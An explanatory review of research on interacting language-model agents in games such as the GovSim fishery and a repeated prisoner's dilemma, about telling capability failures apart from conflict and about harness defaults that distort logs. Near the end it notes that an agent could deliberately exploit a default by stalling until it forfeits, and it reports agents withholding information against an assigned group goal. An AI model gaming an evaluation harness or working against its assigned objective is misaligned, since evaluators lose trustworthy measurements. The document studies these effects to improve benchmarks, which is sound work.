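# Capability failures mistaken for conflict in studies of interacting language-model agents

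## What separates a capability failure from a conflict?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions as well as producing text. Researchers study how these agents treat one another by having several of them play a game. The agents are usually copies of the same model under different names. Each receives the rules and an objective in plain English, exchanges messages with the others, and then answers with a move. A separate program, called the harness, prompts the models, reads their answers, applies the rules and keeps the log.

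Three kinds of game recur in these studies. In shared-resource games, agents draw on a stock that grows back only if they leave enough of it. The standard example is GovSim, a simulation of fishermen, shepherds and factory owners that Piatti, Jin and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In negotiation games, agents trade offers or state positions until they reach a deal or give up. The agents in *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), for instance, could concede, support or oppose. In promise games, players talk before they move and may or may not keep their word. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which, for 15 rounds, two models could make promises and then chose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gave each model 3 points, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector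 got 5 while its partner got nothing. Diplomacy, the board game in which players negotiate alliances and then submit secret orders, is a much larger promise game.

When a lake runs out of fish or an agent breaks a promise, readers naturally treat the log as evidence of disposition, meaning what an agent tends to aim at in dealing with others, not what it is able to do. For example, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gave five agents in a GovSim fishery the power to write laws and expel members, and describes their sacrifice of peers and themselves as a steerable disposition.

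A capability failure is a bad outcome that would not occur if the agent understood, calculated, remembered or executed better, with its objective unchanged. A conflict is a bad outcome that comes from agents competently pursuing opposing objectives. An agent that causes harm by mistake can leave the same log as an agent in a conflict. Conflict does not require malice. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, point out that competent agents acting rationally for the people they serve can still produce a poor result for the group.

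*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict more broadly, as any outcome among agents whose interests partly diverge that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. It includes the resource collapses in GovSim. Piatti and colleagues, who created GovSim, attribute most of those collapses to the models' inability to think through the long-term effects of their actions. The two accounts are compatible because the broad definition considers only the outcome. But that definition is little help in diagnosis, because it groups a botched division with a deliberate grab. Other terms are also used inconsistently. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, treats "propensity" and "disposition" as near-synonyms, while Voudouris (2026) uses "disposition" for both capabilities and propensities.

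### One catch, four histories

In GovSim's fishery, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, the harness removes all five catches at once, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton cap. The harness then reports each agent's catch, and the agents talk. A run lasts at most twelve months. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers.

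The sustainability threshold is the largest total harvest that lets the stock grow back to its present size. If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents catch *x* tons in total, next month's stock is 2(*h* − *x*). The catch is therefore sustainable when 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, or *x* ≤ *h*/2. The agents can take 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 each, but only 30 tons, or 6 each, when the stock is down to 60.

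Now suppose the lake is full and the log has one agent down for 20 tons.

Perhaps the agent calculated that 10 tons was the safe share but took double because each ton is worth $1,000 and the other four might take less.

An agent may also take too many fish because it divided the wrong amount. Dividing 100 tons among five fishermen does give 20 tons each, but that shares out all the fish in the lake instead of the half that they can sustainably catch. An agent that makes this mistake may be trying to be fair.

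An agent that exceeds an agreed limit may also have forgotten it. After the monthly discussion in GovSim, a prompt asks each agent to write down whatever it needs to remember, and later prompts list such notes as memories. One sample memory in the GovSim paper is that the community agreed on at most 10 tons per person. Another, from the same meeting, is about a fund for lake conservation. An agent that kept only the second note would fish the next month without the limit in its prompt. Keeping the limit in the prompt may not be enough either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that web agents' success rates fell from 40 to 50 percent to under 10 percent when the same task sat inside a longer history, even though the relevant information was still available to the model. Because this result comes from web tasks, it makes forgetting plausible in a game like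 GovSim but doesn't show how often it happens there.

The agent may also never have chosen 20. A default action is the move a harness records when it cannot read or accept an answer. GovSim requires the final figure to follow the word "Answer:". If a harness entered 20 whenever it found no figure there, an agent that wrote "ten tons" in the wrong place, or ran out of room before it finished, would be logged as an overfisher. The 20-ton default is hypothetical, but real harnesses do use default actions. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun rechecked the transcripts of their own benchmark, they found that a cap on answer length had led some models to return nothing, and that the harness had silently filled the gaps with fixed actions. They had to withdraw their published profile of one model, Kimi K2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) discloses that it counts an unreadable answer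 as defection after one retry.

Of these histories, only the one in which the agent wanted more involves a conflict. The unreadable answer is a borderline case of incapacity, because the agent may have ignored a format instruction or the harness may have failed to parse a clear reply. Either way, we can't infer the agent's goal from the 20.

A log can also make a model look more cooperative than it was. In the resource simulation of *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), the prompt described a shared stock at risk, and Claude, Anthropic's model, held back its requests to the point of sacrificing its own solvency. But the code granted every request in full, the stock level affected nobody's payoff, and the stock could not collapse. The paper interprets the apparent restraint for the common good as the model following the story in the prompt.

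### Changing one thing at a time

Rerunning the game with something changed can distinguish these histories when the log cannot, because each history implies a different response to the change. The working test has two parts.

A researcher can test for a capability failure by keeping the agent's objective fixed and making the task easier. The agent still aims for long-run income, but the prompt states that 10 tons is the safe share and repeats the agreed limit, and the harness accepts a figure wherever it appears in the reply. If the catch drops from 20 to 10, the agent lacked something that these aids supplied, and removing them one by one will show what it was.

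The next test changes the objective while keeping the burden fixed. It removes the aids, so the sum is as hard as before, and the prompt now asks the agent to maximise the whole group's catch over the year. If the agent's catch drops to 10, it could do the sum all along, and its earlier objective was keeping the catch high. If it still takes 20, greed is a poor explanation. Both changes may matter in the same run, so a full diagnosis tests every combination of the two.

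The test relies only on a thin notion of what a model "wants" or "tries" to do, language that makes some readers uneasy. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They define trying by behaviour, so a model is trying if its output changes when something relevant to the task changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does. An agent that is trying to fish at the sustainable level should go from 10 tons to 6 when the stock falls from 100 to 60, and its catch should not depend on whether it is named John or Kate. An agent that shares out the whole lake would go from 20 to 12, which is a consistent attempt at a wrong formula and easy to distinguish from answering 20 whatever the stock.

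In practice it is hard to change only one thing. Piatti and colleagues came close to the first half of the test by adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, with the correct number filled in, the resource will shrink next month. The sentence spares the agent a calculation, but it may also change what the agent aims at, because it draws on moral philosophy, where "what if everybody did that?" is a way of judging whether an act is permissible. If agents do better after such a prompt, that is good evidence that they lacked something but weaker evidence about what they lacked.

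Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, avoid the problem when designing their tests. They warn that a propensity test also measures capability whenever its situations vary in difficulty, so they write questions easy enough that ability should not hold any model back. That works for a multiple-choice question about risk, but a simulated fishery is harder to simplify because foresight and arithmetic are a large part of the task.

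Economists have had the same dispute about people. In a public-goods game, players put money into a pot, the experimenter multiplies it and splits it equally, and a player who cares only about earnings in that round should give nothing. People give anyway, either out of kindness or because they misunderstand the game. One way to separate these explanations is to replace the other players with a computer, so that the task stays the same but giving benefits no other player. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* did this and found that most participants still showed confusion about the payoffs. The dispute continues in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), which responds to a paper that claimed confusion could not explain the giving.

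### Self-harm and obedience

The first check, which needs no reruns, is whether the agent hurt itself by its own stated objective. GovSim's prompt gives each fisherman the goal of maximising his income in the long run. Catching ten tons a month for twelve months earns 120. If all five take 20 in the first month, the lake is empty and each has earned 20. If one agent keeps taking 20 while the other four stay at 10, the stock goes from 100 to 80 to 40 and runs out in the third month, leaving the heavy fisher with at most 60. An agent that foresaw this and cared about the goal in its prompt would not overfish, so hurting itself this way suggests inability.

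Whether taking 20 tons harms the agent itself depends on the other four agents, so the catch alone doesn't prove a capability failure. If the others cut their catches to 7 or 8 tons each, the total stays at 50, the lake survives, and the agent lands 240 tons over the year. If the agent expects them to take 25 tons each, the lake will collapse whatever it does, and restraint only leaves more fish for them. A competent agent could take 20 tons in either case, either gambling that the others will cut back or catching what it can before the fish run out.

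The agent may also be pursuing something other than the stated objective. In the run that ends in the third month, the heavy fisher forgoes at least half its possible income but still finishes ahead of everyone else, which is a success if its aim is to win. There is evidence that something like this happens. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) told ten agents to maximise the group's revenue in a game where the sender lost nothing by passing on information. Groups running on OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, reached 17 percent of the possible output. When the harness answered all requests for information automatically, they reached 95 percent. The agents had most of the skill they needed but were still failing at their assigned goal.

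The stated objective also matters because someone wrote it. GovSim's prompt gives each fisherman the goal of private income and invites it to persuade the others to change their behaviour. An agent that takes 20 tons and talks its neighbours down to 7 is following its instructions well. That is a conflict, but it is better evidence of what the prompt assigned than of any disposition the model would bring to another task. Piatti and colleagues make the assignment explicit in one experiment, where they add a newcomer whose prompt tells it to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the welfare of the rest. The newcomer's large first catch is clearly not evidence of the underlying model's character. Many studies give every player a milder version of that instruction, which makes it easier to mistake obedience for the model's own disposition. The agents in Yadav and colleagues' study were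 told to serve the group, so obedience cannot explain their withholding.

### Different faults, different remedies

Capability failures and conflicts call for different remedies. A bonus for restraint does nothing for an agent that cannot work out what restraint is, and a calculator may just help an agent overfish if it is already trying to take more. Yadav and colleagues tried one remedy of each kind. One was an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit finished tasks at once. The other paid the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information shared. The payment raised o3's output by 191 percent, and the protocol raised it by 83 percent. For GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model that struggled even when the harness answered its requests, the protocol raised output by 64 percent and the payment by 20 percent. Each remedy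 helped both models, so the results do not separate the two kinds of failure cleanly, but choosing the less effective remedy first would have forgone more than half of the available gain in either case.

Whether a failure comes from limited capability or from conflict also affects what to expect of better models. Errors of arithmetic and memory should become rarer as models improve, but Hammond and colleagues note that greater capability may make results worse where the agents' objectives clash with the desired outcome. A log showing that agents emptied their lakes therefore supports opposite forecasts depending on why they did so. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, nobody can infer from defection in an experiment how agents would behave in real settings without knowing what caused it.

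## What happens when the test program cannot read an agent's answer?

The first cause to rule out is the test program, because a move that the model never made is not evidence about its aims or its arithmetic. The program limits the length or time of the model's answer, parses the text to find a move, checks that the move is legal, sometimes allows a retry, and substitutes a default action if everything else fails. Any of these steps can put behaviour into the log that the model did not choose.

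### From text to move

Models write in tokens, chunks of text often shorter than a word, and the test program usually caps the tokens per answer to control cost. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and this hidden reasoning counts toward the cap. A model that reaches the cap before it finishes reasoning returns an empty answer. The cap in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's benchmark was 1,024 tokens, and its effect varied widely between games. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini returned nothing in 1,101 of 1,280 turns in a bluffing game, but in only 19 of 1,920 turns in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

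Time limits cause the same problem. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate shipping rates in a simulated freight market, with a limit of 90 seconds per call. The largest DeepSeek-R1 model they tested took about 92 seconds on average and reached a deal on 2.5 percent of market days. The paper attributes this as much to the workstation as to the model, which did not fit in the memory of the workstation's single graphics card. On better hardware, the same model might have appeared willing to trade.

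If some text does arrive, the parser must extract a move from it. A strict parser rejects any reply that isn't in the expected format, while a lenient one guesses. In the auction that Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran as a control, the parser used the first number anywhere in the reply when it found no properly formatted bid. This overwrote 1 to 11 percent of three models' bids. Another of their games asked two players to converge on the same word. The parser extracted the literal word "word" from cut-off replies so often that it became the second most common word recorded as a match.

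The legality check can be too loose or too strict. In the bluffing game, each player privately received a number from 1 to 6 and then had to claim a number at least that high. The prompt stated this rule, but the harness never enforced it. When the harness could not read an answer, it recorded a claim of 1 by default. If a player holding a 5 gave an unreadable answer, the harness therefore logged an illegal claim and scored it as honest.

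The freight market shows the opposite fault. A reply there had an action and an amount, and the amount had to be empty unless the action was an offer. In one negotiation a small DeepSeek model chose "accept" and filled in a price, 3022.19, three times in a row. The harness turned down all three replies and the model forfeited the negotiation, which the rules treat exactly like a rejection. The model had tried to say yes and the outcome was a no. (A well-formed yes could have failed too, since the harness also blocks acceptances outside a negotiator's price limits, but that is a different problem.)

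Those three attempts were the original call and two retries. Retries fix occasional slips but help little when the cause persists. For example, a model that runs out of tokens on a prompt once will probably run out again. Retries can also hide a weakness, because a model that usually needs three attempts leaves the same list of moves as one whose first attempt is valid, unless the harness also logs the attempts. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues logged them and found that the share of valid first attempts ranged from 25 to 98 percent across models and roles.

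When the retries run out, the harness still has to enter a move. Most games have no move that means "no answer", so the designer picks a real one as the default. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's benchmark, the harness recorded a missing answer as a defection in the prisoner's dilemma, a claim that could not be a bluff in the bluffing game, and a bid of half the player's private value in the auction, which is the theoretically optimal bid. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave no usable answer in 78 percent of its turns in the dilemma, 99.5 percent in the bluffing game and 89 percent in the auction, so the defaults made it look hostile in the first game, honest in the second and rational in the third.

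### The audit of a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found all this by checking their own first release against the raw transcripts. In the benchmark, seven models played 1,855 games in every possible pairing, including against themselves. The repeated prisoner's dilemma accounted for 400 of these games and 12,000 moves. The release attributed 1,920 of those moves to Kimi K2, but in 1,498 of them the model had returned nothing and the harness had silently entered a defection.

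Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77 percent at the start of the game to 5 percent by the end, which looked like the strategy of an opportunist that builds trust and then exploits it. The first release credited the model with "strategic defection timing" and ranked it top in this game. It did win, because defecting against a cooperator scores highest, and the models that were really answering never even drew against it.

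Across all models, the empty answers also produced a false trend. The table compares cooperation among non-empty answers with the cooperation the test program recorded. The share of replaced moves is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Rounds | Replaced moves | Cooperation, non-empty answers | Cooperation, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5.1% | 0.945 | 0.897 |
| 3–4 | 9.9% | 0.954 | 0.859 |
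| 5–6 | 12.6% | 0.938 | 0.820 |
| 7–8 | 14.5% | 0.930 | 0.795 |
| 9–10 | 14.9% | 0.894 | 0.761 |
| 11–15 | 15.1% | 0.895 | 0.760 |

Recorded cooperation falls by almost 14 percentage points, but by 5 points among the answers that the models actually gave. Most of the difference comes from Kimi K2 returning no answer more often as the game went on, perhaps because it had a longer history to reason about. A reader who knows the theory of repeated games could easily attribute the whole fall to the way cooperation often breaks down as a game nears its end.

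To separate real moves from invented ones, Pechon-Elkins and Chun built a validity mask, which labels each move valid or invalid. A move is valid if the recorded action matches the one that can be recovered from the model's raw reply. An empty reply always fails, and a cut-off reply fails if the harness replaced its action with a different one. A model keeps its rating in a game only if at least half of its moves in that game are valid. The mask can be built only if the harness has saved the raw replies.

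The cooperation rates in the table use a looser test that accepts any non-empty reply. This matters for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because the cap often cut its replies short, and the parser then took a move from the unfinished reasoning, where a model may mention defection only to argue against it. Under the full mask, 77 percent of its moves in the dilemma count as valid. The late-game cooperation rate of roughly 0.90 is therefore a much better estimate than the recorded 0.76, but it probably still includes some moves that Gemini had not settled on.

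The defaults also distorted the results of models that had answered properly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rate models by which opponents they beat, much as chess federations rate players. In the prisoner's dilemma, forced defections lowered the other models' ratings by 116 to 144 points. In the bluffing game, the other models gained 43 to 176 points by beating opponents that were not really playing. When the two silent models were removed from the bluffing ratings, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 626 points to 136.

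The first release reported that models good at judging a partner's confidence were bad at the bluffing game, with a correlation of −0.95. Only four models had valid ratings in both games. Removing the silent models from the results would not have been enough, because the remaining four had earned their ratings partly against silent opponents. With those ratings, the correlation is −0.98. When the ratings come only from valid games, it is −0.36, with an uncertainty range from −0.96 to +0.85. These games cannot show whether there is a trade-off between empathy and adversarial skill, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the claim.

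They withdrew Kimi K2's profile, which included a "rationality" score that turned out to describe the parser, and stopped using the auction as evidence that their games measured something more specific than general competence. A similar error at the analysis stage led them to retract another result from the first release, that rewording the bluffing game stopped two models from bluffing at all. Every model had answered, but the analysis code looked for the game history in a field that the reworded versions left blank, found no observations, and reported the bluff rate as zero. The corrected rates show no change for Claude Haiku, at about 0.59, and a rise from 0.08 to at least 0.65 for GPT-4o-mini.

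### How far a default can move a rate

The arithmetic behind the false decline is simple enough to apply to any study that reports how many moves its harness replaced:

recorded rate = (1 − *d*) × true rate + *d* × default

Here *d* is the share of moves that the harness replaced with a default, and the true rate is the rate among the models' actual answers. For a cooperation rate, the default counts as 1 if it is cooperation and 0 if it is defection.

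Over the whole prisoner's dilemma, the harness replaced 12.6 percent of moves. Take a true rate of 0.895, the figure for rounds 11–15. If the default is defection, the recorded rate is 0.874 × 0.895 + 0.126 × 0 = 0.782. If the default is cooperation, it is 0.874 × 0.895 + 0.126 × 1 = 0.908. The same agents, giving the same answers, would cooperate 78 percent of the time in one paper and 91 percent in another. (The recorded 0.76 comes from the late rounds, where *d* was 15.1 percent.)

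The error in the recorded cooperation rate is *d* × (default − true rate), so it is largest when the default differs most from what the agents usually do. With mostly cooperative agents, the defection default lowers the recorded rate by 11 points, while the cooperation default raises it by only 1. With agents that cooperate 10 percent of the time, a cooperation default would more than double the recorded rate, to 21 percent, and a defection default would barely change it.

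A diluted rate can match a theoretical prediction by coincidence. The first release of the benchmark gave a predicted bluffing rate of 34 percent for players with low numbers, and the recorded rate in the last two rounds was 34.4 percent. But a third of those moves were defaults that could never count as bluffs, and the rate among real answers was 51.5 percent. The prediction was also wrong. Pechon-Elkins and Chun solved the game as the harness ran it and found an equilibrium rate of two thirds for those players.

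One limit of the formula is that the "true" rate describes only the answers that arrived, which may not be typical. A model's reasoning may run longer before a defection, in which case the cap would filter out defections and overstate the model's cooperation. The opposite is equally possible. Over all rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among the answers that arrived averaged 0.92. The overall rate would be 0.80 if every missing move had been a defection and 0.93 if every one had been cooperation. The two defaults therefore give the lowest and highest possible rates, and the gap between them is always *d*. For Kimi K2 alone, that gap is 78 points, which is too wide to support a profile of the model's behavior.

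The formula's other limit is that it assumes the invented defections don't affect the remaining moves. In a repeated game, the partner sees the invented defection and may retaliate. A validity mask will keep that retaliation because it is a real answer. Some benchmarks would then count the damage twice, because they score retaliation as a separate behaviour. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 24 games in which players' interests partly conflict, is one example. The effect was probably modest in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's data, since the models that were answering kept cooperating in 85 to 99.5 percent of their moves. Among models quicker to punish, one player's failure to answer could set off mutual retaliation.

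### Other harnesses, other defaults

Like Pechon-Elkins and Chun's harness, the one in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* defaults to defection. A 2025 contest for game-playing agents defaulted to cooperation instead. In its three-player prisoner's dilemma, every invalid action was replaced with cooperation, without a retry, according to the organisers' report, *MINDGAMES* (2026). The contest drew 944 agents from 76 teams, and its released data contain 7,556 games of the dilemma with no recorded errors. *MINDGAMES* acknowledges that this is partly a result of the default. In the contest's troop-allocation game, where agents had to split at most 20 units among three fields in a fixed format, 8.5 percent of final-stage games contained an error. The agents probably made errors in the dilemma too.

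When the test program counts an unreadable answer as cooperation, it hides real conflict rather than recording false conflict. An agent that tries to retaliate but garbles its answer looks forgiving, and an opponent that defects against it gets the full 5 points. It is unknown how often this happened, but someone could find out from the released logs, which keep the exact text of invalid actions.

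Forfeits look stricter and avoid attributing to an agent an answer it didn't give, but they still reward other players. In the contest's version of Mafia, where villagers try to identify hidden killers, two consecutive invalid votes eliminated a player. The top-ranked small agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while an opponent made an error in 129 and forfeited in 61. *MINDGAMES* concludes that this ranking mostly measured who survived other agents' mistakes. It suggests reading any leaderboard that way when more than about 30 percent of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length.

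In the freight market, an agent that ended a day without a deal scored zero. This could help carriers, because they could lose money by trading. A simple rule-based carrier lost an average of $61 a day, while the DeepSeek model that kept timing out lost 40 cents because it almost never traded. By the paper's statistical test, the DeepSeek model did better. Shippers usually made money, so scoring zero hurt them. The rule-based shipper averaged $1,163 and the DeepSeek model $3.80. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues warn that this problem makes their smallest models look better than the middle-sized ones on the carrier side.

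The same choice arises in Hanabi, a purely cooperative card game in which partners see each other's cards but not their own and exchange a limited supply of hints. As Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) explain in *The Convention Gap*, a discard restores one hint, while a wrongly played card loses one of the three shared lives. A harness that discarded a card whenever it could not read a move would avoid losing a life. But the deck has only one 5 of each colour, so an automatic discard could put a perfect score out of reach, and in the log it would look like a partner's carelessness.

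Dropping the affected games changes who remains in the sample. The contest discarded games that hit a timeout and did not log them, so a slow agent's worst moments were missing from its record, whereas such moments dominated the record in the freight market. Fukushima and colleagues had a similar problem with human players. They excluded 420 unfinished games and note that this selects on outcome, since people may abandon a game because it is going badly.

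### Is valid output a capability worth scoring?

Some designers would reply that none of this needs correcting, because an agent that cannot produce a legal move in the required format is a worse agent, and a benchmark that ignores such failures will overstate how well the agent would do in practice. If a freight company's software garbles its acceptances, the company's goods do not get moved, whatever the intended message was.

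A genuine formatting error is a capability failure, and developers can improve an agent's ability to produce valid moves. Between the contest's open stage and its final, the share of games with errors fell from 85 to 39 percent in a word-clue game and from 78 to 50 percent in Mafia. Several of the strongest teams reduced errors by checking each action against the rules before sending it, or by forcing the model's output into a fixed structure.

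But that is a reason to score validity, which a default action doesn't do. It records a formatting failure as a defection, a kindness or an optimal bid, and adds it to a score meant to measure something else. Nobody can then recover either quantity from the total. Whether a model gives a readable answer also depends partly on the test setup. Kimi K2 failed under a cap that the researchers had set, and its successor, Kimi K2.5, returned no empty answers when they later ran it in the bluffing game. The DeepSeek model failed on a particular graphics card. Such failures are relevant to a customer who will impose the same cap or use the same card, but they are not evidence about how the model treats others.

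The sensible response is to report validity separately. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do roughly this in *GameWorld*, a benchmark of 34 browser games that includes a separate analysis of whether actions are valid. The game pauses while the model computes its next action, so the main score does not depend on speed, and a separate real-time version measures the effect of slowness. For games with several players, *MINDGAMES* lists the games in which an agent caused an error separately from those in which it witnessed one. It also separates errors that ended the game from errors that did not.

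A study of cooperation should at least state the default move and report the share of moves it replaced for each model, game and stage of play. A single pooled figure is not enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pooled share was 12.6 percent, but nearly all the replaced moves came from one model, and their share grew over time in a way that produces a false trend. The study should also report the cooperation rate among valid answers next to the recorded rate. Logging what the agent submitted separately from what the game carried out, as Xie and colleagues do, makes any mismatch easy to find.

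When the test program has replaced many of an agent's moves, the only real fix is to rerun the games with a higher limit on answer length. Pechon-Elkins and Chun retracted the affected claims instead of rerunning the games, so it is still unknown how Kimi K2 would have played the prisoner's dilemma with room to finish its answers.

A rerun also helps avoid excusing too much, because some unreadable answers may be deliberate. An agent that knows the default can exploit it. For example, a carrier that receives only loss-making offers does better by stalling until it forfeits than by closing a deal. A reply that stops in the middle of a calculation was probably cut off by the token cap, and raising the cap should fix it. If the model has plenty of room and still writes a fluent paragraph declining to choose, the refusal is its answer, and masking it as missing data would discard evidence of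 unwillingness.

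## Do shared resources collapse because agents are greedy or because they miscalculate?

Even when the recorded catches are the agents' own, a lake can end up empty for two obvious reasons. The agents may have wanted more fish than the lake could supply, or they may have miscalculated how much they could take. Piatti and colleagues blame poor foresight, which is close to miscalculation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which studies commons where one agent may seize whatever is left, repeats this as an established finding. The evidence for it is decent but less direct than the word "established" would suggest.

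### The 2024 results

GovSim uses the same arithmetic in three scenarios. One is the fishery. The other two are a pasture, where five shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on 100 hectares of grass, and a river, where five factory owners each pollute 1 percent of the water for every pallet of widgets they make. Grass and clean water regrow as the fish do, so the safe share from a full stock is always 10 per agent.

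Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three stories. They count 15 models, though their tables list 16. GPT-4o did best, with groups that lasted the full year in 8 of 15 runs, a survival rate of 53.3 percent. Claude 3 Opus lasted the year in 7 runs, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eleven models never did, and seven of them exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are very weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The study is now useful mainly as a worked example of how to diagnose why a shared resource collapses.

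In GovSim, agents fish before they first talk, so a group that empties the lake in the first month has never negotiated or broken an agreement. Only the five agents' private decisions about how many tons to catch can explain the collapse.

The story made a large difference to those answers. GPT-4-turbo kept the lake alive for 12 months in all five runs and lost the pasture after two months in all five. Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four runs out of five and ruined the river in the first month every time. A general appetite for more should show up in all three stories. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has one quantity to track, while the pasture has both grass and sheep. That fits GPT-4-turbo but not Opus, which did slightly better with sheep than with fish. A story may also change what an agent thinks is expected of it, since overfishing is a familiar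 cautionary tale and making widgets is not. (Five runs are also weaker evidence than they sound, because the researchers had turned the models' random variation down to zero.)

The selfish newcomer is the only agent in the study that was certainly greedy. In the fishery, groups of four ordinary GPT-4o agents and one selfish newcomer lasted 12 months in all five runs, while five Claude 3 Haiku agents with the neutral prompt emptied the lake in the first month. The comparison is uneven, because only one agent in five was told to be greedy and the other four had three months to settle on a limit before it arrived. In the pasture and the river, groups with the newcomer collapsed after about four months on average. Still, a group with a deliberately greedy agent can avoid collapse, so instant collapse under a neutral prompt is poor evidence of greed.

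### Quizzes that predict survival

To find out what the failing models lacked, Piatti and colleagues wrote four sub-skill tests of abilities that the game requires. Each test had 150 problems, generated by putting different numbers into a template. For each test, they fitted a straight line across the models to predict survival time from accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in survival time that the line accounts for.

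| Quiz | What the model had to answer | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | Next month's stock, if every agent takes a given amount | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | How much it would take itself, with no discussion | 0.92 |
| Threshold, with assumption | The largest safe catch per agent, given that all catch the same | 0.76 |
| Threshold, from beliefs | The same, without that assumption stated | 0.82 |

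Models that scored well kept their resource alive for longer, which is consistent with miscalculation causing collapse, but a correlation across models can't establish the cause. A stronger model tends to be better at arithmetic, at following instructions and at keeping track of a conversation, and its developer may also have trained it more heavily to be considerate. Any of the other traits could lengthen survival even if arithmetic had no effect, and a test of an unrelated skill might have predicted survival too. The correlation also rests on few cases, because eleven of the 16 models lasted less than two months on average.

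The sustainable-action quiz has the highest R² but is the least informative about why resources collapse. It states the rules and the current stock, then asks how many tons the model would catch this month, in nearly the same words as the game. An answer counts as correct if it is sustainable, so a model fails whether it knows the safe share and chooses to take more or cannot work the share out. The quiz predicts survival so well at least partly because it repeats the first month of the game.

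The threshold quizzes ask only for a calculation, so a greedy model could pass them. Some models passed them and still depleted the resource. In the fishery version, Meta's Llama-3-70B calculated the safe share every time when told that all catches were equal, and 76 percent of the time when not told. Yet it chose a sustainable catch in only 4 percent of the action problems and emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Claude 3 Opus had similar results in the river version, scoring 100 and 99 percent on the threshold quizzes and 10 percent on the action quiz. Both models could do the calculation when asked. They may have been greedy, or they may not have done the calculation when deciding how much to take.

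### The number inside the moral argument

The study's best-known result comes from warning each agent what will happen if everyone takes more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization. They expected it to make the collective consequences vivid, so that an agent inclined to take as many fish as it can would reconsider after picturing five agents doing so. But the warning gives the agent the answer to the hardest calculation in the game, phrased as moral reasoning, without asking it to picture anything.

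On average the sentence added four months of survival and 29 units to each agent's total catch. The average hides wide differences, as the months survived without and with the sentence show for some of the models:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
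| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

(The paper labels the second row GPT-4, but the improvements it reports there are measured from GPT-4-turbo's scores.)

That leaves two readings: either the number helped, or the moral framing changed what the agents aimed at.

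GPT-4o's results in the fishery suggest that the sentence helps through the number it gives rather than through moral appeal. Its groups never collapsed, with or without the sentence, but without it they were too cautious and each agent caught only 71 tons over the year. With it, each caught 117, close to the maximum of 120. A moral appeal to restraint gives an agent no reason to fish more, whereas a figure of 10 tons corrects both overfishing and excessive caution. Claude 3 Haiku's results also fit this reading. It almost never found the safe share in the fishery quizzes (9 percent with the assumption, 3 percent without), but once it had the figure, it survived all year and landed 109 tons per agent.

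Llama-3-70B fits this explanation less well. It made the same jump in the fishery, from one month to twelve, although it could already do the calculation when asked. The sentence must therefore have done something other than supply a number the model couldn't calculate. It may have prompted the model to do the calculation, or changed the model's aim. The sentence didn't help Llama-3-70B in the pasture, perhaps because the wording there is hard to parse. It warns against each shepherd taking more than the stated number of flocks, "consuming 10 hectares of grass".

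Asking what happens if everybody does the same can be a method of calculation that requires no concern for others. *Kant-Q* (2026) used trial and error to train simple learning programs, not language models, on the GovSim fishery. When one program learned a single action for all five agents, each agent caught the full 120 tons. Programs that learned separately from a shared team reward also kept the fish stock from collapsing and averaged 113 tons, but they split the catch unevenly.

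A control experiment could separate the two readings by testing each half of the sentence on its own. Some agents would get only the number, for example that a total catch of 50 tons, or 10 per boat, lets the lake refill. Others would get only the appeal to consider what would happen if all five boats caught as much as theirs is about to. A third group would get both, and a fourth would get neither.

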